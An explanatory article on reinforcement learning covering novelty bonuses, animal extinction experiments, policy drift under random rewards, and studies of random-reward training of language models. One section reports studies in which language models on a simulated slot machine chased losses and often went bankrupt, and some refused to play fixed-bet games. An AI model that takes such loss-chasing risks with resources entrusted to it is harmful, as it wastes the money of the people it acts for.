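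Random network distillation (RND) was designed to avoid the television problem. The "random" in its name refers to the weights of one network, not to the rewards. These weights stay frozen while a second network learns to predict the first one's output for each state the agent visits, and the squared error is the agent's bonus. The frozen network always gives the same output for the same image, so the error can fall to zero even if the image came up by chance. But if the television never repeats an image, the second network may keep making errors and the agent may still get stuck watching it.

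In the undated preprint *Does Novelty-Based Exploration Maximize Novelty?*, Mahankali, Hong and Agrawal doubt that RND works by measuring novelty. In a small grid world, its bonus rose in some places during training instead of falling steadily. By episode 20, the trained agent also earned only 0.62 in bonuses, while a policy that moved at random would have earned 21.5.

They therefore replaced RND's bonus with a potential-based shaping bonus, which doesn't measure novelty. The potential is a random network, and they draw new random weights for its last layer at intervals. Wiewiora showed that shaping is equivalent to changing the agent's initial value estimates, so a random potential resembles random optimism about some states and pessimism about others. This makes the method similar to randomised value functions, although the equivalence doesn't strictly cover PPO, which they used.

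The comparison used 13 Atari games, chosen because RND does much better than PPO on them. On a scale where PPO scores 0 and RND scores 1, random potentials scored 0.73 overall. The score fell to 0.37 without the redrawing and to 0.40 with random rewards that lacked the potential-based form. Adding normally distributed noise to the rewards also did much worse than random potentials.

Scores for individual games varied widely, from −0.80 on Road Runner to 2.29 on Bowling, with only five runs of each. On Montezuma's Revenge, random potentials scored 0.22. Mahankali and colleagues attribute this to their random bonus never fading, whereas RND's tends to shrink during training.

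## Does unpredictable reward make learned behaviour last longer?

Animals usually keep up a learned behaviour for longer after rewards stop if it was rewarded only some of the time (partial reinforcement) than if it was rewarded every time. Psychologists call this the partial reinforcement extinction effect, where extinction is the fading of a behaviour once its rewards stop. *Avian Emotions* describes the effect as common to many species and conditions. The basic learning rules of reinforcement learning predict the opposite, that behaviour rewarded every time will last longer.

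### Pigeons that pecked for occasional food

The psychologist B. F. Skinner first rewarded rats intermittently in about 1930, when he was running short of food pellets. In *Schedules of Reinforcement* (1957), Ferster and Skinner reported on about 70,000 hours of recorded behaviour, mostly from pigeons pecking a key for grain. On a fixed-ratio schedule, food follows every nth peck. On a variable-ratio schedule, the number of pecks needed varies unpredictably around an average.

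One pigeon got food on a variable schedule, once every 360 pecks on average. When Ferster and Skinner switched it to a fixed schedule, with food after every 360th peck, the bird began to pause after each reward, and in the third session it made only 250 pecks in the last 70 minutes. The long pauses went away when they restored the variable schedule. Both schedules gave the same average reward per peck, so the difference came from predictability. A peck just after a meal sometimes brought food on the variable schedule but never on the fixed one.

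Pigeons that had been rewarded on a variable-ratio schedule pecked thousands more times after the food stopped. The last column shows the number of these pecks divided by the average number that had been needed to earn one reward.

| Earlier schedule | Pecks after food stopped | Rewards these would have earned |
|---|---|---|
| One reward per 110 pecks | 3,000 at about the original rate | 27 |
| One reward per 173 pecks | 5,000 at the original rate | 29 |
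| One reward per 360 pecks | 8,000 before pecking almost ceased | 22 |

Another pigeon, whose food had become available after unpredictable lengths of time, made 18,000 pecks at a slowly falling rate. These are records of individual birds, and Ferster and Skinner usually studied only two birds on each schedule.

In 1939, the psychologist Lloyd Humphreys compared partial with constant reinforcement in people. He followed a light with a puff of air to the eye, either every time or on a random half of trials. Once the puffs stopped, people who had received them on only half the trials kept blinking at the light for longer. Hilton (1967) noted that the effect was easy to reproduce when animals had to act for a reward, but very hard to show when a signal simply preceded food or shock.

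Later experiments with signals did find that unpredictable reward made learned behaviour last longer, and the effect could be large. Gallistel (2025), in *Reconceptualized Associative Learning*, cites one in which reward followed only one signal in ten during training. Extinction then took ten times as many unrewarded signals as it did when reward had followed every signal. However, partial reinforcement did not change how many rewards the animals needed to learn the response.

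### Why the simplest learning rule gets this wrong

Psychologists use a version of the Q-learning rule, the Rescorla–Wagner model, in which several signals share one prediction. For a single action with no later rewards, each unrewarded trial multiplies the value estimate by 1 − α, where α is the learning rate. An estimate that starts at V₀ therefore falls after n such trials to

V₀ × (1 − α)ⁿ

Suppose α is 0.1 and the agent gives up when its estimate reaches 0.1. After training with a constant reward of 1, the estimate starts at 1.0 and takes about 22 unrewarded trials to fall to 0.1. If only half the training trials had a reward, the estimate starts at about 0.5 and takes about 15 unrewarded trials. If one in ten had a reward, it starts at 0.1, so the agent should give up almost at once.

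Changing the rule's details doesn't make it predict that behaviour lasts longer after 50% reward. With a constant step size, the estimate under 50% reward fluctuates by about 0.11 around 0.5, so the 15 trials could be anywhere from 13 to 17. If the agent instead weights all trials equally, then after 100 training trials the estimate takes 900 unrewarded trials to fall to 0.1 following constant reward, and 400 following 50% reward. If the agent gives up when the estimate falls to a tenth of its starting level, the rule predicts no difference between the schedules.

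GRPO may produce no extinction, because a language model learns nothing from a group of rollouts that all earn the same reward. Once rewards stop completely, the behaviour persists whether the earlier rewards were constant or random, unless another part of the training objective weakens it.

### Has the situation changed?

The main explanation is that animals try to work out whether the rewards have ended. After constant reward, a single omission is strong evidence of a change. Under 50% reward, five omissions in a row still happen by chance 3% of the time. Under 10% reward, 33 omissions in a row are about as likely.

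An agent can use Bayes' rule to decide when to stop if it also has an estimate of how often rewards end. Suppose it knows the usual reward probability and thinks that, before each trial, there is a 1% chance that rewards end for good. It should conclude that rewards have probably ended after one omission if every trial used to be rewarded, after six in a row if the reward probability was 50%, and after 22 in a row if it was 10%.

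This gets the direction right but not the proportions, since the animals in Gallistel's example needed ten times as many unrewarded signals to stop responding after 10% reward as after 100%. He argues that animals track how often rewards come per unit of time, rather than the probability of reward on each trial. If rewards arrive at random moments with an average wait of μ, the chance of waiting a time t without one is e^(−t/μ). That chance falls to 3% when t is about 3.5 times μ, however long μ is. Rewarding one signal in ten makes the average wait ten times as long, measured in time spent with the signal on, so extinction should take ten times as many signals.

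In Gallistel's account, the brain keeps a record of when rewards occurred. It compares the reward rate up to each past moment with the rate over the whole record, giving more weight to differences that rest on more data. The moment with the largest weighted difference is the most likely time of a change. If that difference exceeds a threshold, the brain bases its new estimate only on what happened after that moment. With a constant step size, by contrast, old rewards lose influence at the same speed whether or not anything has changed.

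Some evidence suggests that animals judge what an omission means. In *Rats distinguish between absence of events and lack of evidence*, rats learned to expect sucrose after a light. The experimenters then showed the light without sucrose, and for some rats a metal plate covered the place where the sucrose would have been. When they later removed the plate, these rats searched for sucrose more than rats that had been able to see there was none. The rats whose view was blocked seem to have treated the reward as hidden, whereas a program that stores every unseen reward as zero would treat both cases alike. The plate may instead have made extinction look like a different situation, so what the rats learned there did not carry over.

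Animals can also learn that a reward is no longer available without repeating the action that used to produce it. *Resistance to Extinction*, a textbook chapter, describes an experiment in which rats that had learned to associate the end of a runway with the absence of food stopped running to it sooner.

Uncertainty can't explain all the persistence, though. If each peck had an independent 1 in 360 chance of food, the chance of 8,000 failures in a row would be less than one in a billion. Ferster and Skinner's pigeon kept pecking long after it had enough evidence that the food had stopped. A hungry bird alone in a box may have little better to do, so even a tiny chance that the food will return can make pecking worthwhile.

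It is also unclear whether the effect depends on reward per trial or reward per second. Most experiments change both, because skipping half the rewards halves both. *Probability and Rate of Reinforcement in Negative Prediction Error Learning* (Sanderson, Austen and colleagues, 2025) separated them by giving mice either a 20-second signal that always ended in food or a 10-second signal that did so half the time. Both signals gave an average of one reward per 20 seconds of signal. Responses to the two signals then faded at similar speeds.

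The mice had still noticed the difference, because they searched for food more just after the signal that food had always followed. The statistical evidence against an effect on extinction was modest, at about three to one in one experiment. Sanderson and colleagues also cite several experiments in which rats did show the effect when reward rates were matched, and they have no firm explanation for the disagreement. A calculation based only on reward per second fits the results from their mice better than the results from those rats.

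### Memory and frustration

*Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* summarises two older theories of what an animal learns during unrewarded trials. In sequential theory, an animal on partial reinforcement learns that a run of unrewarded responses can lead to a reward. In frustration theory, it learns to continue while it feels frustrated or expects to be. In both theories, an animal that is always rewarded has no chance to learn this, so when extinction begins, it has not learned how to respond to the memory of unrewarded trials or to frustration.

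The sequential idea is easy to build into an agent by including the number of omissions since the last reward in its state. The learning rule that failed before can stay the same. Suppose the agent acts on every training trial, considers only immediate rewards, starts all its estimates at 0 and uses a learning rate of 0.1. After constant reward, "one omission" is a new state with a value of 0, so the agent stops after the first missing reward. During 200 trials with 50% reward, it meets that state about 50 times and learns a value close to 0.5. It meets "five omissions" about three times and learns a value of about 0.14. The value it learns for "six omissions" is about 0.08, so if it stops when the value is below 0.1, it continues until the sixth omission.

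*Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* reports that a reinforcement learning agent built by Redish and colleagues used the time since its last reward to tell situations apart, and that it showed the partial reinforcement effect. In *A flexible and generalizable model of online latent-state learning*, the effect instead comes from the learner's changing beliefs about which hidden situation it is in. *Affective–associative two-process theory* presents a neural model that covers both the usual effect and its reversal.

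These models were built to explain animal behaviour. Their success shows that memory or inference is enough to produce the effect, but agents built for other purposes need not show it. For example, a deep Q-network that sees only the current screen can't tell the first missed reward from the sixth. A network with memory might learn to, if its training included both temporary and permanent losses of reward.

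### Rewards that don't depend on behaviour

In *"Superstition" in the Pigeon* (1948), Skinner gave food to eight hungry pigeons at regular intervals, whatever they were doing. Six of them developed distinct habits, such as turning in circles or swinging their heads. Skinner proposed that the food strengthened whatever a bird was doing when the food arrived, so the bird was more likely to be doing the same thing the next time. One bird hopped from side to side thousands more times after the food stopped.

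Ferster and Skinner warned against accidentally creating such superstitious habits when training pigeons. If a clock delivered the food, they recommended irregular intervals, presumably because the same movement would then be less likely to coincide with food repeatedly.

John Staddon and Virginia Simmelhag repeated Skinner's experiment in 1971 and recorded what the pigeons did throughout the interval between meals. Soon after a meal, the pigeons turned, walked about or did other things that varied from bird to bird. As the next meal approached, nearly all of them pecked near the feeder. Accidental reward should have given different birds different habits, so it doesn't explain this shared behaviour well. Staddon and Simmelhag concluded that much of what Skinner had seen was how pigeons naturally behave when food is far off or about to arrive.

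Rats can also learn that a signal is irrelevant even when it often coincides with an important event. Gallistel describes an experiment by Robert Rescorla in which one group of rats received shocks only during a tone, about one every four minutes. Another group received shocks at the same rate whether or not the tone was on, so the tone and shock coincided just as often. Only the first group learned to fear the tone, while the second learned to fear the chamber. The rats had in effect compared the shock rate during the tone with the background rate, much as a policy-gradient method compares a reward with a baseline.

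Researchers studying learned helplessness tested what happens when nothing an animal does makes a difference. In 1967, Martin Seligman and Steven Maier gave pairs of dogs the same electric shocks, but only one dog in each pair could end them by pressing a panel. Later, the dogs were put in a box where they could escape shocks by jumping a barrier. Most of the dogs that had had no control failed to escape, while those that had had control usually learned to.

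Reinforcement learning offers one explanation. If no action changes the average number of shocks, all actions are equally good, and even a small penalty for moving makes staying still the best policy. An agent that carries this policy into the new box will rarely jump, so it gets little evidence that jumping now works. But in *Learned Helplessness at Fifty* (2016), Maier and Seligman largely reversed their original account. Drawing on later brain research, they argued that passivity is the default reaction to prolonged shock, and that animals learn that they have control. If so, the partners did not learn their passivity from the uncontrollable shocks.

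### Language models at the slot machine

Slot machines reward players unpredictably, and people keep playing through long runs of losses. *Why are Some Games More Addictive than Others* reports that evidence on partial reinforcement in gambling is sparse, but it cites evidence that frequent gamblers take longer than recreational ones to stop responding after partial reinforcement. The difference could come from years of gambling, or people who are slow to stop may be more likely to become frequent gamblers.

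In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) gave six language models a simulated slot machine. The researchers use "addiction-like" to describe a pattern of choices and do not claim that the models feel cravings. Each game began with $100. Each bet had a 30% chance of paying three times the stake, so a model lost ten cents per dollar bet on average. A model could stop at any time, and when the prompt gave the odds, the best choice was to stop immediately.

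Each model played 1,600 games with a fixed bet of $10 and 1,600 in which it could bet between $5 and $100. No model went bankrupt in more than 3.1% of its fixed-bet games, but with variable bets the bankruptcy rates ranged from 5% to 72%. After a loss, the bet as a share of the remaining money rose by 58% on average with variable bets and by 10% with fixed ones. The 10% rise came only from having less money left, since a $10 bet is a larger share of $90 than of $100.

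Larger bets make bankruptcy more likely, so Lee and colleagues also ran a comparison with the same maximum bet in both conditions. They compared models that had to bet the maximum each time with models that could bet any amount up to it. Across three models, letting them choose the amount still raised the average bankruptcy rate by 7 to 45 percentage points.

The next test, on Llama 3.1 8B, was designed to find the source of this difference. The model went bankrupt in 2% of games with a compulsory $70 bet, 5% when it chose its bet once and had to keep it, and 85% when it could choose again every round. Lee and colleagues conclude that the danger lies in choosing a new bet after a loss. However, the models often refused to start when the bet was fixed. In a similar comparison, Llama bet in only 56 of 100 fixed-bet games and Gemma 2 9B in only 21, so the gap also reflects how willing the models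 were to play.

The prompt also affected how the models gambled. In a second game, with a choice of three losing gambles and a safe exit, asking the models to set their own goals raised bankruptcy from about 19% to 36%. In nearly half of these games, the model raised its target while playing. On the slot machine, telling models to maximise expected value narrowed the gap between fixed and variable betting. The six models date from 2024 and 2025 and were mostly small versions, so the results may not hold for the strongest models of 2026.

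The models' weights did not change during play, so none of them learned to gamble from the slot machine's rewards the way a pigeon learns to peck. Wins and losses affected later bets only through the text the model was reading. The games also did not include extinction, because the odds stayed the same throughout.

The tendency to chase losses must have come from earlier training, the prompt or both. Human writing contains many descriptions of gamblers who raise their bets after losing, and a model trained to predict such text could reproduce the pattern. Lee and colleagues tested for imitation by adding to the prompt an example game in which a player kept raising their bets. The example increased bankruptcy in only one of six combinations of model and betting style, and they conclude that imitation explains little of the gap. But this test only measures copying from the prompt. A model that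 had already learned the pattern from human text would show it without an example, so adding one might make little difference.

For each of the two models with public weights, they also averaged the internal states separately over rounds with unusually large bets and rounds with unusually small bets. They then added the difference between the averages to the model's state as it chose a bet, which made the bets larger. The experiment shows that something inside the models influences betting, but not whether it came from human text or later reinforcement learning.

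Du (2025), in *Mitigating Gambling-Like Risk-Taking Behaviors in Large Language Models*, puts more weight on training, arguing that agents can develop harmful habits when optimisation favours immediate rewards over long-term accuracy. Du proposes training models to be more averse to losses and better at judging probabilities, and reports that this reduced risky behaviour. However, that result doesn't show that training on unpredictable rewards caused the behaviour.

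A direct test would train two copies of a model on games, giving one copy a constant reward and the other a random reward with the same average. The experimenter would then stop the rewards and compare how long each copy kept playing. The training method would have to keep adjusting the model when every reward is zero, which rules out GRPO in its basic form.

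## What does an agent learn when the reward is pure noise?

When a fair coin decides every reward, no action is better than another, but the agent's policy can still change a great deal. Suppose buttons A and B each give 1 on heads and 0 on tails. An agent that estimates the value of each button ends up with equal estimates and chooses between the buttons arbitrarily. An agent that adjusts its action probabilities directly can settle on one button permanently or drift between preferences, depending on its update rule.

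### Equal values, arbitrary choices

If the learning rate shrinks suitably, Q-learning's estimates for both buttons approach 0.5, the average reward. In an endless task with a discount factor of 0.9, they approach 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5.

The agent still has to choose between the buttons, and their average rewards usually differ slightly by chance. After 100 presses of each button, the difference has a standard deviation of about 0.07, and after 10,000 presses of each, about 0.007. An ε-greedy agent that explores 10% of the time presses the button with the higher average 95% of the time, however small the difference, so someone who saw only its choices might think it had found a better button. If the learning rate is constant and the agent keeps exploring, its estimates keep fluctuating and the preference never becomes permanent.

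How the software breaks ties can also decide the outcome. If both estimates start at 0, the agent might always take the action with the higher estimate, or the first on the list if they tie. With A listed first, it then presses A forever, because no reward is negative and so A's estimate never falls below B's.

### A rule that locks in

The linear reward-inaction rule works on the probability p of pressing A, without estimating values. After a reward, it raises the probability of the button just pressed by a fraction α of the room left:

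p ← p + α(1 − p)  after a reward for A

p ← p − αp  after a reward for B

Under this learning rule, a press without a reward changes nothing. The rule belongs to a family of models that Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller developed in the 1950s, and engineers later studied it as a "learning automaton".

Under a fair coin, an agent that starts at p = 0.7 ends up pressing only A with probability 0.7 and only B with probability 0.3. The proof takes four steps:

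1. The expected change in p is zero. The agent presses A and gets a reward with probability p/2, which adds α(1 − p). It presses B and gets a reward with probability (1 − p)/2, which subtracts αp. These contributions cancel, so if many agents start at 0.7, their average stays at 0.7.
2. The agents nevertheless spread out. The expected squared change in p is ½α²p(1 − p). Because the expected change is zero, the expected value of p(1 − p) falls by exactly this amount, so each press multiplies it by 1 − α²/2.
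3. The expected value of p(1 − p) therefore shrinks to zero, which is possible only if p approaches 0 or 1. With α = 0.1 it halves every 138 presses. After 1,000 presses, at most 3% of the agents can still have p between 5% and 95%.
4. If a share h of the agents ends at 1 and the rest at 0, their final average is h. The average has stayed at 0.7, so h is 0.7.

The probability of pressing the losing button never reaches zero, but it shrinks so fast that the agent presses that button only a finite number of times. *When can the two-armed bandit algorithm be trusted?* (Lamberton, Pagès and Tarrès, 2004) proves this for constant step sizes and for any shrinking step sizes whose squares have an infinite sum.

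The agent would settle on one button even without the coin, because its own choices are random and the rule strengthens whatever the agent happens to do, much as Skinner supposed food did for his "superstitious" pigeons. If both buttons always gave a reward of 1, the expected squared change would double and the agent would settle about twice as fast.

Biologists call the same process genetic drift. Suppose a gene has two variants that are equally good for survival, and each generation inherits a random sample of the previous generation's copies. As *Structural Drift* explains, the expected number of copies of a variant stays constant, but sampling eventually leads to its fixation (every copy is of that variant) or extinction. With N gene copies, the variance of the change per generation is p(1 − p)/N, where p is the variant's current share of the copies. An agent with α = 0.1 has the same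 variance per press as a population with 200 copies.

*Allelic Entropy and Times until Loss or Fixation of Neutral Polymorphisms* gives the expected time until one variant takes over as proportional to

−[p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)]

This is largest when the variants start at 50% each. If one starts at 99%, the process takes about 8% as long.

Steps that shrink quickly can stop the drift before the agent settles on one button. If α is 1/2 on the first press, then 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the expected value of p(1 − p) falls only to about 72% of its starting value. Lamberton and colleagues prove that with these steps the agent always keeps some probability on both buttons if they are equally good, and always converges to the better one if they are not. But the agent learns very slowly. When the buttons give rewards with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, the average probability of pressing the worse one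 falls no faster than n^−0.2 after n presses, so reducing it tenfold takes at least 100,000 times as many presses.

With constant steps, drift can make the agent lock in on the worse button. For the same two buttons, a starting probability of 50% and α = 0.1, an approximation from population genetics puts the chance of this at about 2%. *Reinforcement Learning*, an early survey of the field, points out that smaller steps make it rarer. According to *On ergodic two-armed bandits* (2009), mathematicians first found conditions under which the rule always converges to the better arm thirty years after it was invented.

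### A rule that wanders

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, showed that linear reward-inaction is a special case of REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method. Policy-gradient agents usually adjust the log-odds θ = ln(p/(1 − p)) instead of p, which is the two-action case of a softmax policy. With step size η and baseline b, the update is

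θ ← θ + η(r − b)(1 − p)  after pressing A

θ ← θ − η(r − b)p  after pressing B

The expected change in θ is proportional to the gap between the buttons' average rewards, so under a fair coin it is zero. The variance of the change is

η² [0.25 + (b − 0.5)²] p(1 − p)

The log-odds therefore wander, in smaller steps as the agent comes to favour one button. With η = 0.1 and b = 0.5, a typical step is 0.025 when p is 50% and 0.005 when p is 99%. The table shows roughly how long, on average, an agent that starts at 50% takes to first favour either button this strongly.

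| Probability of the favoured button | Average number of presses |
|---|---|
| 90% | 9,600 |
| 99% | 94,000 |
| 99.9% | 840,000 |

Unlike linear reward-inaction, this rule never settles permanently on one button. A process with zero expected change and steps of limited size either converges to a finite value or swings without limit in both directions. The log-odds can't converge, because at any finite value the agent still presses both buttons and the steps don't shrink to zero. The agent is certain to reverse its preference eventually, but the average wait to return from 99% to 50% is infinite, so the two rules can look the same over a run of ordinary length.

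The starting policy also matters less under this rule. Because the expected log-odds stay constant, an agent that starts at 70% on A reaches 99% on A before 99% on B in about 59% of runs, not 70%.

### Committing too early

Some policy-gradient methods can converge on a worse action even when the rewards are informative. Natural policy gradient divides each update by the probability of the action taken, which speeds up learning when the agent knows the exact gradient. For small steps, linear reward-inaction is the two-button version of this method with a baseline of 0. Researchers often interpret PPO as a relative of natural policy gradient.

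Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, compare how strongly different methods commit to an action by considering what would happen if the agent kept sampling it. Under the ordinary softmax gradient, the probability of trying anything else shrinks in proportion to 1/t after t updates. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite, so the agent is certain to try something else eventually. Under the natural gradient, the probability shrinks exponentially. If it started at 1/2 and halved with each update, the agent would have a 29% chance of never trying another action.

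Mei and colleagues prove that if an algorithm commits to some worse action as quickly as to the best one, its error can't shrink faster than 1/t unless it sometimes fails to find the best action. They assume rewards without noise, so these failures come entirely from the agent's random choice of actions.

*Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) describes agents that got stuck on the worse of two actions, even though one action always gave a reward of 1 and the other always gave 0. The agents used the natural gradient with a baseline of −1, so even a reward of 0 made the action just taken more likely. In 100 runs of 200 steps at each of three step sizes, 5% of agents got stuck at the smallest step size, 14% at the middle one and 22% at the largest.

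Plain softmax gradients are safer in theory. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) proves that they converge to the best action despite noisy rewards, given a small enough constant step size. *Small steps no more* (2025) extends this result to any constant step size. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) covers some policies in which actions share parameters.

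These guarantees don't apply to pure noise. The 2024 proof assumes that no two actions have the same average reward. *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) bounds how much probability the agent gives to worse actions over time, but the bound is inversely proportional to the smallest gap between average rewards. Under pure noise that gap is zero, so the bound is infinite.

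### What limits the drift?

When a fair coin decides the reward, a baseline equal to the average reward minimises the variance of the softmax update. Baselines of 0 and 1 both double that variance. With a baseline of 0, an update can only strengthen the agent's preference for the button it just pressed, and with a baseline of 1, it can only weaken that preference.

Chung and colleagues tested the natural gradient on three actions worth 1, 0.7 and 0, comparing a low and a high baseline with equal variance. Some of the 15 runs with the low baseline settled on the action worth 0.7, while all 15 with the high baseline reached the best action. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that using the policy's expected reward as the baseline can ensure convergence to the best action when rewards have no noise. But Mei and colleagues show that if the baseline exceeds the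 best reward, every update makes the chosen action less likely and the policy never settles.

A larger batch reduces the drift because averaging each update over B presses divides its variance by B. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds the same scaling for GRPO, where the sampling noise shrinks as one over the square root of the number of rollouts in a group.

Drift can also affect language models with a perfect checker, because two correct answers to the same question earn the same reward. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, conclude that GRPO leaves the ratio between the two answers' probabilities unchanged on average, so batch noise can eventually eliminate one of them. *Rate or Fate?* assumes a different form of the gradient, under which the more common correct answer becomes more probable relative to the other even without noise. When the reward is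 pure noise, this systematic gain disappears and only the drift remains.

Halving the step size η cuts the variance of each update to a quarter but also halves the speed of real learning. An agent that makes twice as many updates to compensate still ends up with half the drift variance.

A penalty for leaving the starting policy works differently, because it pulls the agent back. The usual penalty is a weight β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For two buttons, it adds an average pull of

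−ηβ p(1 − p)(θ − θ₀)

to each update, where θ₀ is the starting log-odds. With η = 0.1, b = 0.5 and β = 0.1, an agent that starts at 50% typically stays between about 41% and 59%, however long it trains. But the penalty also holds back useful learning. If A really is better by 0.2, the best policy under this penalty presses A only 88% of the time.

*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) concludes from a similar model that REINFORCE and GRPO inevitably lose diversity without such a penalty. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar also consider a bonus for policy entropy, which makes the probabilities of different answers more equal instead of pulling them towards the starting policy.

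### How many runs would reveal the difference?

Suppose a researcher regards A as the correct button but trains an agent with linear reward-inaction on rewards decided by coin tosses. If the agent starts with a 70% chance of pressing A, 70% of runs will end with it pressing only A, which looks like successful learning. The chance that every run ends this way is 34% with three seeds, 17% with five, and 4% with nine. If the agent starts at 50%, the chance is 3% with five seeds.

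Estimating a change in the average score takes more runs. If final scores are either 0 or 1 and average 0.7, their standard deviation is 0.46, so it takes about 84 runs before a change of 10 percentage points equals two standard errors.

Choosing the best result makes pure noise look even more like learning. Just over three quarters of the runs that start at 70% reach 90% at some point, so a researcher who stops training when the probability is high will report too many successes. Mei and colleagues recommend running fast algorithms several times and keeping the best run, which makes sense if the reward is informative. If each run has a 22% chance of failure, four runs will all fail only 0.2% of the time. But if the reward is a coin toss and the agent starts at 50%, the best of five runs will end on A 97% of the time. Researchers should therefore fix the length of training in advance and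 report every run.

Early progress can be misleading even when the reward is informative. In *Zero Collapse* (2026), agents learned to bid in a simulated auction where a small change in the bid could abruptly change the reward. At one learning rate, the agents improved with all three random seeds, then dropped to almost no reward and stayed there for the rest of training.

Control runs can help identify the cause of a change:

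- Starting agents at 30%, 50% and 70% on A tests for drift. Under linear reward-inaction with a fair coin, the share that ends on A should match the starting probability. With an informative reward and small steps, most should end on A from every start.
- Reversing the order of the buttons in the software shows whether tie-breaking produces the preference.
- Replacing the coin with a constant reward of 0.5 separates two sources of noise. With a baseline of 0, the policy still drifts because of the agent's own random choices. With a baseline of 0.5, it doesn't move at all.
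- Shuffling the rewards of an informative task among the agent's actions keeps the frequency of rewards but removes their connection to behaviour. If agents improve as much with shuffled rewards as with the originals, the information in the rewards can't explain the improvement.

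## Did random rewards improve language models at mathematics?

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters and extra training in mathematics, on rewards decided by coin tosses. Its score on MATH-500 rose from 49.4% to 70.8%. Rewarding correct answers raised it to 78.5%. The gain from coin tosses is surprising because training on purely random rewards should make a policy no better on average.

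Another group has since reproduced the rise, so the dispute is mostly about how to explain it. The prompt may have made the untrained model score below its true ability, or the model may have already seen the test problems.

### The experiment

The researchers trained with GRPO for 300 steps on DeepScaleR, a collection of mathematics problems with answers. At each step, the model wrote 16 rollouts for each of 64 problems, and the researchers used these 1,024 rollouts for eight updates. They applied no KL penalty and changed only the reward between the main runs.

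| Reward | What earns a 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | An answer that matches the reference | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | An answer that matches the untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| Incorrect answer | An answer that matches a majority answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Coin toss | Chance alone, with probability 0.5 | 21.4 |
| Format | Any response with something in the box for the final answer | 13.8 |

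Incorrect answers can still carry useful information. Shao and colleagues suggest that many of the wrong answers were close to the right ones, so the reward favoured largely sound reasoning. The model also had to state an answer in a readable form to earn a reward. A reward decided by coin toss favours neither sound reasoning nor readable answers.

If most of the responses rewarded by coin toss are correct, most of the unrewarded ones are too, and GRPO makes those less likely. The correctness of the rewarded responses therefore doesn't explain why coin tosses work.

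Shao and colleagues also tried reward probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.001. In each case, the model's performance fluctuated for a while and then rose by 15 to 20 points, though the speed of improvement varied. The gain at 0.001 is especially surprising because, with 1,024 rollouts per step, only about one response per step would earn a reward, and more than 98% of groups would produce no update. With a probability of 0, no group produced an update and the model did not change.

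When the researchers repeated the coin-toss training with several random seeds, the standard algorithm improved the model consistently, so lucky drift doesn't explain the result well. Without clipping, the model did not improve meaningfully on average, although some runs did very well by chance. The researchers therefore attribute the consistent gains to a bias that clipping introduces.

### Which models and tests improved?

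The gains were smaller on newer problems. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard competition problems, coin tosses added 10.2 points and correct rewards added 15.3. On AIME 2025, whose problems were written after the models' training data ended, rewards other than correct ones changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. A gain of 4.5 points is one or two more problems solved, and according to the paper, differences below about 2 points may mean nothing.

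The paper also reports gains on AMC, another set of competition problems, but the figures in its text for coin tosses, incorrect answers and format are identical to those for MATH-500. This looks like a copying error.

Most other models did not benefit from coin tosses:

- Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a smaller model from the same series, improved only after about 100 steps and gained just 4.9 points on AMC.
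- The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly with every reward except the coin toss.
- The OLMo 2 models stayed roughly flat on spurious rewards and improved substantially only with correct ones.
- Llama 3.1 8B Instruct improved only when the reward was informative, and spurious rewards could make Llama models worse.
- Three models that had already had reinforcement learning barely changed under nearly any reward.

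In this paper, the large gain from coin-toss rewards depended mainly on one model, Qwen. Many researchers had tested new training methods on Qwen, so Shao and colleagues warned against drawing conclusions from it alone.

### Answers written as code

Qwen2.5-Math-7B had the unusual habit of writing Python code in its answers, although it had no way to run any. It predicted the program's output and continued from there, which Shao and colleagues call code reasoning. Before training, 65% of its MATH-500 answers contained Python code. During training with coin-toss rewards, that share rose gradually to 95.6%.

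The untrained model was right 60.9% of the time when it reasoned in code and 28.0% when it didn't. (A table in the paper gives 35.0% for answers without code, but only 28.0% fits the overall score of 49.4%.) If these accuracies had stayed the same while the share of answers using code rose to 95.6%, the overall score would have reached about 59%. On this rough estimate, the increased use of code accounts for ten of the 21 points gained. The model must also have become more accurate in at least one of the two styles, or have switched to code on the problems where it helped most.

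The paper's own breakdown supports this. On average across the different rewards, 58% of the model's improvement came from problems where it switched from ordinary language to code.

To test whether code reasoning causes higher scores, the researchers made Qwen2.5-Math-7B begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python." Its score rose by 15.0 points, to 64.4%, without further training. The same sentence reduced Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a reward for any response containing the word "python", and its score also rose.

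Other results show that more frequent use of code doesn't explain all of the improvement. When the format reward applied only to responses without Python, it stopped helping, but the incorrect-answer reward still worked just as well on MATH-500 under the same restriction. A reward for avoiding repetition also improved the model. With correct rewards, the use of code rose at first and then fell as the model got better at reasoning in words. This suggests that correct rewards improved the model in a way that more frequent use of code could not.

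### Were the starting scores too low?

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in seven popular reinforcement learning papers with official figures and standardised evaluations. They concluded that most of the papers had underreported how well the models did before training. Some trained models scored lower than an untrained one did when measured properly. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, they used a standardised result of 64.3% instead of 49.4%.

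The difference comes largely from the prompt. Shao and colleagues used the official Qwen prompt. Their appendix reports that the untrained model scored 49.4% with that prompt, between 55.8% and 63.2% with three other sensible ones, and 68.8% when the prompt contained a passage of meaningless Latin placeholder text. The same team's *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* presents the placeholder result as a finding in its own right. The placeholder text added 19.4 points without any training, almost as much as 300 steps of training on coin-toss rewards.

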